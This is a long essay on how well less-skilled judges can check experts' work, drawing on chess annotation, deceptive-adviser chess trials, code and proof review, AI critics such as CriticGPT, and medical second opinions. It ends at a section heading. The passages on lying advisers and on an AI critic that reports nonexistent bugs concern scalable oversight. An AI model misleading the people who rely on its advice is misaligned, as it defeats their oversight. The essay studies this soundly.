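Alexander Alekhine annotated the 110 games of the 1924 New York tournament, three years before he became world champion. In *Analytical Corrections, Additions and Enhancements*, Kingston compared Alekhine's notes with the analysis of the engine Rybka 3. About two-thirds of the games needed comment, even though Kingston ignored minor differences of around half a pawn. But he found that Alekhine's judgment held up much more often than not.

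Some of the mistakes were elementary. In one note, Alekhine recommended taking a rook, which would have allowed a quick checkmate. In another, he criticized his own 24th move against Fred Yates, which was the best move, and recommended one that would have let White force a draw.

Kingston thinks Alekhine would never have made some of these mistakes in a game. Many of them come near the end of long variations, where checking by hand was exhausting. Mistakes in a book could also go uncorrected for decades, since there was no opponent to punish them.

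The two-thirds figure sounds worse than it is, because each game contains many judgments and some of Kingston's comments add an interesting line without correcting an error. If Alekhine had made 20 independent judgments per game and been wrong in only 5% of them, 64% of the games would have contained at least one mistake. Kingston doesn't count the individual judgments, so we cannot work out Alekhine's true error rate from the two-thirds figure. He rates Alekhine's annotations about as accurate as those of Lasker and Euwe, who were also world champions, and finds only Botvinnik's and Fischer's markedly more accurate.

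Annotators also usually know who won. The chess historian Edward Winter calls the resulting trap "annotating by result", and his best example comes from a book about Alekhine by Pablo Morán. In a game that Alekhine won as White in 1944, White's seventh move gets an exclamation mark. The same position occurs in a game from 1945, but this time Alekhine was Black. There the book criticizes the same move and recommends another. The quality of the move cannot have changed, so at least one of the two notes is wrong. (Alekhine only drew the second game, so the annotator may have been favouring the hero of the book as much as the winner.)

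Knowing the result can also mislead annotators about where a game went wrong. In 1985, Kasparov beat the German grandmaster Robert Hübner in a match game. Winter reports that Raymond Keene, an English grandmaster, called Hübner's 14th move "an inexplicable retreat" and asked why he had not pushed a pawn instead. Kasparov called the retreat an excellent idea and showed that the pawn move would have failed. According to Kasparov, Hübner's fatal errors were his 27th and 30th moves, which Keene did not comment on.

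Hübner thought such verdicts were usually too easy. In an interview with Dirk Jan ten Geuzendam, *I have seen that I don't understand too much about chess* (1997), he objected to the idea that one can simply call a move good or bad. He had just spent 4,000 hours on a book with 25 annotated games, about 160 hours per game, and still described it as full of errors.

Engines have since let weaker players correct stronger ones. When Kasparov published a history of the world champions, he invited readers to send in corrections. *Sorokhtin takes on Kasparov* (Müller and Friedel, 2004) presents six from Sergey Sorokhtin, a construction manager in St Petersburg with no chess title. Kasparov had found a move that he thought would have saved White in a famous game from 1896. Sorokhtin used the engine Fritz to find a win for Black against it. Karsten Müller, a grandmaster, checked all six corrections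 and found no errors.

Sorokhtin could correct Kasparov because a few moves are enough to refute a claim, and an engine can find them. But he was also a strong enough player to occasionally beat grandmasters in fast games, and he said that using an engine well requires a feeling for which positions are critical, since the engine can be mistaken too. The six cases are also a selection of his successes, so they don't show how often he was wrong.

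There seem to be no systematic figures on how often annotators' marks disagree with an engine, or on how far a game's result sways them. Researchers could measure both fairly simply by giving annotators the same games with the true result, a false result or no result, and comparing their marks with an engine's evaluations.

### Choosing between honest and lying advisers

Annotators have to come up with better moves themselves, while a judge with advisers only has to choose among the moves they propose. Choosing should be easier, unless some of the advisers are lying.

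Miller and colleagues proposed to study this situation by training some engines to help a player and others to make the player lose. A deceptive adviser would have to find moves that look good to a human but turn out badly a few moves later. An honest adviser would also have trouble convincing the player, because the best move may look strange and a liar can offer the same reassurances.

*Deception Chess*, a forum post by an organizer who goes by Zane, describes a small trial with human advisers. The player, Alex, had an estimated rating of 800 to 900 and faced an engine estimated at 1200 to 1300. Without help, his expected score under the Elo formula would be only 5% to 15%. He could discuss each move with three advisers rated about 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest adviser, and the other two wanted Alex to lose.

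Alex won. He had concentrated on judging the moves and did not try to test the advisers. He took agreement among all three as a strong sign that a move was good, but he avoided positions that looked risky even when most of the advisers recommended the move. He believed that every move he played came from at least one adviser. He recognized many of these moves as good but would not have considered them himself, and he found comparing the suggestions much easier than finding the best move.

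He was much less successful at judging the advisers. At the end, he put 70% on one of the liars being the honest one.

The liar had earned this trust partly by accident. On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, wanted Alex to put his queen on an aggressive square. The liar also thought this was the best move, so he made up a story that the queen might get trapped there. Alex believed him and played a quieter move. Engine analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Zane's move would have been a serious mistake, and that the quiet move was best.

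This makes the win hard to interpret. The liars gave mostly good advice in the first half of the game to gain trust, and the one Alex trusted was waiting for a good moment to betray him. The engine then played so badly that no such moment came. Miller and colleagues had predicted that deceptive advisers would face this difficulty, because a player who gets enough good advice may reach a position they can win without more help.

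A second game went worse for the player. Max was new to chess and unsure of its notation, and his three advisers were rated about 1900 on a chess website. Again one was honest and two were lying. On move 22, a liar suggested taking a rook, which would let White take Max's queen on the next move. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but Max was short of time and took the rook immediately. White took the queen and checkmated him eleven moves later.

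Afterwards, Max said he had been sure that the adviser who suggested the capture was lying. He was right, but he had followed the advice anyway and lost. Alex won despite trusting the wrong adviser. Knowing who is lying doesn't help much if a player has to move before working out what to play instead.

The skill gap may also have changed what the advisers could usefully discuss. With Max, they could hardly talk about anything more than one or two moves ahead, so they discussed general strategy instead. This made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions, because Max could not check general principles against the board. Alex could follow more of the specific move sequences.

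But two games, the only ones the organizer ran, are very little evidence. The players, opponents and advisers all differed, and neither player played a comparison game without advisers. Max would probably have lost anyway, and Alex's opponent may have been weaker than its estimated rating. A larger trial could use a design that Miller and colleagues suggest, in which the player picks a move before hearing any advice and may then keep it or switch to a proposed one. Scoring the first and final choices with an engine could show how well the player finds moves and how much judging the advice improves on that.

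### When the strongest move is bad advice

Alex sometimes turned down a strongly recommended move because he did not trust himself to handle what came next. This could be sensible even if an engine rated the move highly, so the engine's rating may not be the right standard for judging his choices.

Suppose one move wins by force, but only if the player then finds five difficult moves in a row. Another move keeps a modest advantage, which the player would convert into a win 60% of the time. An engine would recommend the first move. A player who finds each difficult move 95% of the time should play it, because they will win 77% of the time. A player who finds each one 80% of the time will win only 33% of the time, and should choose the second move. The first move is better only for players who find each difficult move more than about 90% of the time.

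Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* that in real chess, people often copy a move that an engine recommends and then fail to follow it up. They studied this problem with a game in which each side consists of a strong and a weak chess program. Before every move, a coin toss decides which of the two partners moves, and the partners cannot consult each other. The strong partner therefore has to leave positions that the weak one can handle. The weak partner is Maia, a program trained to imitate people rated about 1100 on the website Lichess.

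They then built a strong partner that takes this into account. It looks at the opposing team's reply and its own team's next move, considering every combination of strong and weak partners who might make them. It then picks the move with the best average chance of winning. Its team scored 66.5% against a team led by Leela, one of the strongest engines. In ordinary chess, without partners, the program scored 14.0% against Leela.

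The costs of single moves show where the difference came from:

| Average loss in the chance of winning, per move | New program's team | Leela's team |
|---|---|---|
| Strong partner | 1.37 points | 1.16 points |
| Weak partner | 3.37 points | 4.21 points |

A judge who used an engine to rate the strong partners' moves would have preferred Leela's, although Leela's team lost most of the points. The new program's own moves were slightly worse, but it more than made up for this through its effect on the two weak players' mistakes. It made its partner's next moves easier and set traps for the opposing weak player. Setting traps is not part of guiding a partner, so the 66.5% overstates how much the program helped its partner.

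The program could also predict its partner unusually well, because it could simulate the exact version of Maia it played with. Its median score fell to 53.3% when its partners were models of 23 individual Lichess players and it had only a generic version of Maia to predict their moves. It still did significantly better than Leela with 18 of the 23. All the partners were programs, and Hamade and colleagues name tests with human players as a next step.

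Grandmasters seem to make the same adjustment. In "hand and brain" chess, one player names a type of piece and a partner decides how to move it. Hamade and colleagues report that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura often chooses a weaker option when he thinks it will suit his partner better.

### Positions that are equal only for engines

Even with an engine's evaluation of a position, we may not know which side a human should prefer. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, selected 1,661 early-game positions that Stockfish rated within a tenth of a pawn of equality. People reached these positions about 16 million times in Lichess games in October 2025. For each position, Park compared White's actual score with the score that the players' ratings predicted.

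In a typical position, the two differed by about 2 percentage points. White did better than expected in some positions and Black in others. To rule out chance, Park divided the accounts at random into two groups and measured each position separately in both. Positions tended to favour the same side in both groups. In 71 of them, the difference was in the same direction in both groups and was at least 5 percentage points, about the effect of a 50-point rating lead. The pattern reappeared in games from June 2026, even among accounts that were not in the October games.

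The disadvantaged players also took longer to move. In the most lopsided positions, they spent about 67% more time on their next move than players on the better side.

Preparation, rather than the positions themselves, may explain both the results and the extra time. People choose their openings, and those who steer towards a particular position may have studied it at home, while their opponents have to work out their moves during the game. Park compared positions within the same opening, which removes some of this effect, but players specialize in narrower lines too. An experiment that assigns people to each side at random could separate the two explanations, and Park has planned one. Most of the games were also very fast, so the differences may be smaller when players have hours to think.

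Differences of this size hardly matter for scoring human judges. Two percentage points correspond to about 20 rating points, far too little to explain why strong players disagreed with Fritz by more than a whole level on average. These differences matter more to someone choosing between two moves that an engine rates as equal. A coach who knows which of the two resulting positions people tend to lose may give better advice than the engine.

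## Experiments with planted errors in code and proofs

Researchers plant errors in code or a proof, or choose a text whose errors they already know, and ask readers to find them. They do this because no engine can rate a line of code or of a proof the way Stockfish rates a chess move. A *hit* is a real error that a reader reports. Hits and false alarms (sound steps reported as errors) together show how well a reader can tell sound steps from unsound ones.

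The number of errors a reader catches doesn't by itself show how well they can tell correct steps from wrong ones, because a reader who objects to every line will catch every error. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes. None found all seven. Developers who reported more real holes also tended to report more holes that didn't exist, so some of the apparent difference in skill may have come from how readily they reported problems. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

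These experiments test judgments of validity, not progress, because researchers plant only lines that are wrong.

### Code with known faults

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) compared three ways of searching for faults in programs. Between 1982 and 1984, 32 professional programmers and 42 students searched four small programs containing 34 known faults. Code readers worked out what each part of the program did, without running it, and checked this against the specification. Functional testers ran the program on inputs they chose from the specification. Structural testers chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once.

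The professionals found 5.1 of the roughly nine faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. They mostly used functional testing in their work and believed it was the most effective method, but they found more faults by reading. Across all methods, they found about half of the faults but thought they had found three-quarters.

Experience helped a little. The eight most senior professionals, with an average of 15 years of work, found 5.0 faults per program, compared with 4.2 for the middle group and 3.9 for the juniors. Across all 74 participants, years of experience explained only about 5% of the variation in the number of faults found. In chess, ratings explained 44% of the variation in how well players judged positions. This doesn't show that skill matters less in code, because chess ratings are based on results and years of experience are not.

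Reviewers seem to differ in how well they find errors. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed code with two planted defects, and roughly a third found neither, a third found one and a third found both. If finding one defect were independent of finding the other, at least half of the reviewers would have found exactly one. Reviewers who found one defect were therefore more likely to find the other, although this may reflect effort as much as ability.

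What reviewers look for can matter more than how long they have worked. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 146 people reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Some got a version that pasted whatever the user typed straight into a database query, so an attacker could type in commands. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a textbook example. The others got a version that let employees buy a negative number of holidays, for which the company would pay them. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a security flaw, without saying which, and let those who had missed it look again.

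In a second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) gave 150 developers code with two flaws: it wrote sensitive data to a log, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly. This time, some developers got ordinary instructions and others were asked from the start to look for security problems.

| Flaw | Found without a security prompt | Found with one |
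|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 81% |
| Negative number of holidays | 21% | 32% |
| Sensitive data in the log | 3% | 46% |
| Weak password protection | 21% | 61% |

The first two rows show results for the same people before and after the warning, while the last two compare separate groups. Years of experience did not significantly predict success in either experiment. In the 2021 experiment, frequent code reviewers did better, as did people who thought about security when writing their own code.

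The prompts show that many reviewers knew enough to find a flaw but weren't using that knowledge. Others lacked it. In the 2022 experiment, other groups got a security checklist as well as the prompt, including one group whose checklist was short and written to fit the planted flaws. These groups did not do significantly better than those who got only the prompt. A checklist can remind someone to check how a program protects passwords, but it won't help much if they think MD5 is safe. One participant who missed the problem wrote, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice."

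*Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* describes an experiment with a more indirect nudge, which primed 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in terms of one of three identities. The priming did not significantly change their reviews.

In both experiments by Braz and colleagues, every participant received flawed code, so the results don't show how many false alarms a security prompt would cause on sound code. The experiments also didn't measure whether participants could have written the code themselves. Most participants were working developers, so the results mainly show what competent people miss.

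### Reviewing what an AI wrote

Some researchers have proposed that people check short statements about a program instead of reading all of it. One kind is the *assertion*, a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers each judged about ten assertions written by AI models. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, and neither their programming experience nor their skill in Python predicted their accuracy.

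The hardest incorrect assertion to spot was about a function that lists the numbers two lists share, without repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. The assertion looks right until someone thinks of a list with a repeated number. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

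If one assertion in ten were wrong and reviewers did as well as these programmers, they would be right 71% of the time, while someone who accepted everything without reading it would be right 90% of the time. Only about 17% of the reviewers' objections would be justified. But accepting everything catches no errors, so the reviews would still be worthwhile if missing an error were more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

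The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Better models make fewer errors, but this doesn't necessarily make reviewing easier. If reviewers' error rates stay the same, an even smaller share of their objections will be justified.

Other recent experiments changed only what reviewers believed about the code's origin. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers rated four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to the ratings, but the engineers rated the same code higher when they thought a senior engineer had written it. Physicists may have been sensible to use Joe Weber's record to decide whether to read his paper, but here the researchers assigned the job titles at random, so the job titles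 carried no information about the code.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% when the code was more complex. The researchers also planted faults but did not measure whether the extra time helped participants find them.

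There is therefore little direct evidence about how well people find errors in whole AI-written programs. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists controlled studies of reviewers' fatigue and their tendency to trust automated output as future work.

### Errors in a line and gaps between lines

A proof can fail even if each line looks correct by itself. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie and John Selden asked eight undergraduates to judge four attempts to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. Only one of the attempts was a proof.

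One student had written n × n = 3x and concluded immediately that n is a multiple of 3. The conclusion is true, but the step also needs the fact that 3 is prime. The same reasoning fails for 4, because 2 × 2 = 4 × 1, yet 2 is not a multiple of 4. Another student had in effect assumed that n was a multiple of 3 and shown that n² was one too. The calculations were right, but they proved the converse of the theorem.

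The undergraduates concentrated on details such as the algebra, and fewer than half of their first judgments were right. By the end of the interviews, after they had reread the arguments and answered questions about them, about four in five were right. That is only slightly better than the three in four that someone would have got right by rejecting all four arguments.

For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eyes of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 mathematicians as they read proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were trying to work out why one line followed from the other.

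This helps explain why gaps are harder to find than errors in a single line. Anyone who knows some algebra can see that (3m)² = 6m² is wrong, whatever comes before it. To judge the step from n × n = 3x to "n is a multiple of 3", a reader has to look for a reason that justifies it and decide whether there is one. Finding such reasons is a large part of writing proofs, so a judge who can't write proofs will probably miss more gaps than errors in single lines.

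Experts can also disagree about whether a gap in a proof matters. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 mathematicians to judge a short calculus argument. The argument finds the integral of 1/x by taking the usual rule for integrating x^k, which doesn't work for k = −1, and letting k approach −1. The answer is correct, but the argument does not justify exchanging the limit and the integral.

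About a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the argument, and applied mathematicians were more likely to do so than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when they read the objection, so they had not simply overlooked the gap. An experimenter who counted every acceptance as a miss would be treating a disagreement about standards as a lack of skill. (Computer proof checkers avoid this problem because they accept no gaps.)

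### Can people grade a test they would fail?

Justin Kruger and David Dunning compared doing a task with judging it more directly in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They gave university students a grammar test, then invited back 17 from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. Each graded five other students' answers to the same test. The average correlation between their grades and the true scores was 0.66 for the top group and 0.37 for the bottom group.

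The paper is better known for finding that, across its studies, people in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that this pattern could arise even if weak performers had no special lack of insight. If everyone guessed that they were at the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 50 points on average, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 25. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested 929 people with methods designed to avoid this problem and found little sign that weak performers had a special lack of insight.

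This criticism does not affect the grading result, which compares the grades with other people's scores instead of with the graders' opinions of themselves. But the result is limited because the graders judged answers to the same questions they had struggled with, so judging required the knowledge they had lacked when they took the test. For example, a student who thinks "between you and I" is correct will mark "between you and me" wrong.

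The experiment therefore supports Plato's view for tasks of this kind, though it had only 36 graders. We can't infer from it what happens when checking a step requires much less knowledge than producing it. Even on these tasks, the weak students' grades were better than random.

### Checking a claimed error

As Leike noted, a claimed bug is easier to check than to find, so a critic can reduce the knowledge a judge needs. A reviewer of the holiday program might never think of negative numbers. But if someone writes "enter −5 days, and the company pays the employee", the reviewer only has to multiply −5 by the price of a day to confirm this. A student who misses the gap in the proof about multiples of 3 can still easily check the counterexample with 4.

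OpenAI tested this idea with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to criticize code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues described it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and described them, and the researchers used these examples to help train and test the critic. CriticGPT found more bugs than people paid to review the code. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

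CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. The researchers could make it find more real bugs, but it then also raised more false alarms. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false alarms. They therefore helped mainly by rejecting false claims, as we would expect if checking a claim is easier than finding an error. McAleese and colleagues warned that invented bugs could still mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

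CriticGPT is obsolete, and current models are much better at finding bugs, but a list of real bugs doesn't automatically make a reviewer more effective. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professionals carried out 72 reviews, some of them starting from an automatically generated review. The automated reviews helped them find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and didn't save them time. Reviewers tended to focus on the places the automated review pointed to, so its omissions also affected their reviews.

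Explanations can be less useful than criticism. Kaufman and colleagues added comments to most of the assertions each programmer saw, describing in plain English, and not always correctly, what the assertions checked. Overall, these comments did not improve accuracy. A comment that left out part of what the assertion checked made programmers less accurate than an exact comment did, and more confident than no comment did. Even an exact comment only restates the line, so the programmer still has to think of the list with a repeated number, which a critic could provide.

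AI critics can also lack the knowledge needed to recognize an error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests with five planted bugs each. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years, in every run. Other bugs broke a convention that wasn't stated in the code. One function, for example, applied a flat tax rate where the rate should have risen with income. Detection rates for such bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the convention and the model. When the critic misses such a bug, a human judge who relies on it and doesn't know the convention either has no reason to suspect an error.

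### Which errors readers miss

Basili and Selby sorted their planted faults by type. The percentages below are averages, and some types had very few faults:

| Type of fault | Example | Found by code readers | Found across all three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (8 faults) | Three-letter words count as keywords, although keywords must be longer | 71% | 65% |
| Initialization (2) | The line length starts at 31 characters instead of 30 | 65% | 62% |
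| Control (7) | The program treats an unknown command as "add" | 43% | 53% |
| Interface (13) | The program uses "ZZZ" to mark the end of the input, so it ignores a real record with that name | 47% | 34% |
| Data (3) | A word that occurs twice in a title gets two index entries | 21% | 25% |

Computation faults are often visible in a single line, if the reader knows what the line should do. Interface faults arise where parts of a program meet. For example, using "ZZZ" as an end marker is reasonable in itself, and so is allowing any three letters as a record's name. The error appears only when someone considers both decisions together, so a judge who sees one step at a time may approve both.

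Code readers found about the same share of omissions (56%) as of other faults (54%). They had a specification that said what the program should do, so they could notice when something was missing. Structural testers, who chose their inputs from the code before they saw the specification, found only 39% of the omissions. The developers who reviewed the holiday program were not given a rule that the number of days must be positive, and only 21% noticed the missing check without a warning.

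People with little skill in a task are therefore most likely to catch an error if it breaks a rule they know within a line or two, or if someone else has pointed it out and demonstrated it. They are likely to overlook the absence of a necessary step that nobody told them to expect, or a conflict between two distant steps that are each sound separately. This is partly an extrapolation, because most participants in the code experiments were programmers and none of these experiments measured whether they could have written the programs. If competent programmers miss half of the faults in a program of a few hundred lines, people who cannot program are unlikely to do better without help. A specification would help them notice omissions, but someone who understands the task usually has to write it.

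## Records of practice: second opinions in medicine and code review in companies

Hospitals and software companies keep records of real reviews, in which doctors check each other's diagnoses and programmers check each other's code. In an experiment, by contrast, reviewers know they are taking part in one, and nobody gets hurt if they miss an error. The records show how often reviewers disagree with the first judgment and what they change. They usually don't show who was right, because nobody planted the errors and there is no answer key.

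Still, if two doctors give the same patient incompatible diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. If this happens with 20% of patients, their error rates must add up to at least 20%. But either doctor could have made all of these errors, and both could be wrong about some of the patients they agree on.

Patients also usually seek a second opinion from a doctor who knows at least as much as the first, so most of these records provide little evidence about judges who can't do the whole task themselves.

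### What second opinions change

In 2017, Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, reported on 286 patients whose primary care providers had referred them to its general internal medicine division in 2009 and 2010. Mayo's doctors confirmed the original diagnosis in 12% of cases, refined it in 66%, and changed it completely in 21%.

These shares don't apply to medicine in general. Primary care providers tend to refer the patients they find difficult, so the sample contained few easy diagnoses. James Naessens, who led the research, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed, study says* that "it's not going to be 20 percent wrong every time" someone sees a doctor.

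The sample was also unusual in including every patient referred by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, plus an equal number of randomly selected patients referred by doctors. The first diagnoses made by these groups of clinicians held up about equally well. This is weak evidence that the nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed as well as the doctors, because the groups may have referred different kinds of patients.

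The researchers treated a mismatch between the first and final diagnoses as a sign that the first was wrong. This is plausible, because Mayo's doctors saw the patients later and could order more tests. But a doctor who gets a better answer from more information is not necessarily a better judge, and the first diagnosis may have been reasonable at the time.

*Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of patients who sought a second opinion themselves. In the studies that reported these outcomes, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. The share confirmed is more than four times Mayo's, probably in large part because many of these patients wanted reassurance about a diagnosis that nobody had found difficult.

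Other records vary just as much. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review of studies, reports that the two doctors agreed on the diagnosis 53% of the time in one group of patients and 96% of the time in another. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, only 26 of 173 patients had any diagnosis when they arrived, so most had no diagnosis to confirm.

Doctors seem to disagree more about treatment than about diagnosis. In the spinal group with 53% agreement on the diagnosis, the two doctors agreed on whether the patient needed surgery in only 34% of cases, and the second doctor recommended the same operation as the first in 16%. Greenfield and colleagues cite a similar study of lung cancer, in which the second opinion differed on 9% of diagnoses and 37% of treatment recommendations. A treatment recommendation is a claim about which step is best, and even experts who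 agree on the facts can disagree about that when several steps are reasonable.

None of the 33 studies had a control group or looked for unintended consequences of the second opinion. Patients mostly liked getting one. In an Israeli survey, 91% of those who had sought a second opinion preferred it to the first. But patients also praised second doctors for listening more and being friendlier, so their preference is poor evidence about which doctor was right.

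### Biopsies with a reference diagnosis

In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) used 240 breast biopsies that three experienced pathologists had diagnosed together, and treated those diagnoses as the reference answers. Each of 115 practising pathologists diagnosed 60 of the biopsies, using one slide per biopsy and choosing among four categories: harmless tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer), cancer cells confined to the milk ducts, and invasive cancer.

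The pathologists disagreed with the reference diagnosis 24.7% of the time. They misdiagnosed only 3.9% of the invasive cancers but 52.2% of the cases of atypia. The cases were harder on average than those pathologists usually see, so the overall error rate in practice would be lower.

Elmore and colleagues then simulated second opinions by combining these independent diagnoses. If the first two diagnoses differed, they added a third and took the majority, or the middle diagnosis if all three differed. The error rate fell from 24.7% to 18.1%. When every pathologist saw at least ten breast biopsies a week, it fell from 21.5% to 14.3%.

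If pathologists made independent errors on a yes-or-no question 24.7% of the time, a majority of three would be wrong about 15% of the time. The comparison with 18.1% is rough because there were four categories, but it suggests that the pathologists often made errors on the same slides. The error rate for atypia was above 34% under every strategy.

It also matters which cases get a second opinion. Most American laboratories with a policy on this require one for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. In the simulation, checking only those cases reduced the overall error rate from 24.7% to 23.9%, which could have been chance. Pathologists were already good at recognizing invasive cancer, so there was little left to correct. (A laboratory may still want the extra check, because the treatment is so drastic.)

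The reference diagnoses are also opinions. The three experts agreed unanimously on only 75% of the slides before discussing them. Waiting to see which patients developed cancer would not have settled which diagnoses were right, because removing the tissue and treating the patient change the course of the disease, as Elmore and colleagues point out.

A similar study of skin biopsies compared second readers with different levels of expertise. For Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, 113 general pathologists and 74 specialists in skin pathology diagnosed moles and melanomas, again from a set with many difficult cases:

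| First reader | Second reader | Third reader, if the first two disagreed | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | none | none | 52.8% |
| Generalist | generalist | generalist | 50.1% |
| Generalist | generalist | specialist | 46.0% |
| Generalist | specialist | specialist | 40.7% |
| Specialist | none | none | 40.5% |
| Specialist | specialist | specialist | 36.7% |

When specialists checked a generalist's diagnosis, the error rate was about the same as when one specialist made the diagnosis alone. Checks by other generalists hardly helped. They reduced overly severe diagnoses from 6.1% to 2.9%, but overly mild diagnoses, by far the more common error, stayed at about 47%. A vote corrects an error only if most readers don't make it.

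About 42% of the generalists had interpreted such biopsies for at least 20 years, compared with 12% of the specialists. Years of experience were a poor substitute for measuring skill directly, as they were with the programmers who searched for planted errors.

Neither study reports what happens when a less expert reader checks a more expert one, although both collected the data needed to simulate it. A generalist who objects to a specialist's diagnosis might at least identify the cases that deserve another look. The error rates above suggest that generalists should not make the final decision in such cases, but they don't show how useful the generalists' objections would be.

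### Reviewers who know how the case ended

Doctors also review each other's work after something has gone wrong, and by then they usually know what happened to the patient. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested how much knowing the outcome affects reviewers' judgment. They took 21 cases in which a patient suffered temporary or permanent harm during anaesthesia, and wrote a second version of each that differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent.

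The researchers randomly divided the versions into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study. The anaesthetists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate, or impossible to judge. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the harm changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary.

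The chess annotators may have made the same mistake when they praised a move in a game Alekhine won and criticized it in one he drew. The anaesthesia study by Caplan and colleagues is much stronger evidence because the care was identical in both versions, so the researchers did not need to know which care was appropriate.

A bad outcome can be evidence of bad care, and a reviewer could defend the difference on that basis. A short case description leaves things out, and if poor care causes permanent harm more often than good care does, learning that the harm was permanent should make a reviewer more suspicious. But the anaesthetists had to judge whether the care was reasonable and prudent, and the person giving it could not have known the outcome. A reviewer who wants to judge the steps themselves should rate them before learning how the case ended.

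Reviewers who know the outcome can still disagree about whether a medical error caused it. In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers rated 6% of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable. But in almost every case where one reviewer blamed an error for a death, most of the others disagreed.

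False alarms could explain this pattern, because even a fairly low rate of them can make reviewers greatly overestimate a rare problem. Suppose that 1% of deaths are preventable, and that reviewers recognize 90% of these but also wrongly rate 5% of the other deaths as preventable. They would then rate about 6% of all deaths as preventable, and only about 15% of those ratings would be right.

Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived at least three more months in good health with optimal care. Their work suggested that medical errors killed 5,000 to 15,000 hospital patients a year in the United States, far below the Institute of Medicine's earlier estimate of up to 98,000. Lucian Leape, who co-wrote the institute's report, replied that their sample was too small and accused them of "statistical torturing". A sample of only 111 deaths is a serious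 problem for the estimate of total deaths, but it doesn't explain why reviewers of the same records disagreed so often.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians judged whether hospital deaths or injuries were preventable. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. For deaths, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. They calculated that at a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of a single case before using it to justify sanctions or a change in procedures.

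These numbers fit a standard formula for averaging independent ratings. If one review has reliability r, the average of n reviews has reliability

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If a single review has a reliability of r = 0.35, the average of 8 reviews has a reliability of 0.81, and the average of 17 has 0.90. But reliable ratings can still be wrong, for example if all 17 reviewers judge the care more harshly because they know the patient died.

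Judges with less training already take part in many of these reviews. In about half of the studies, nurses screened the records and doctors then judged the cases the nurses selected. This saves doctors' time, but it works only if the nurses rarely miss a preventable death, since nobody checks the records they screen out.

### Nurses who could stop doctors

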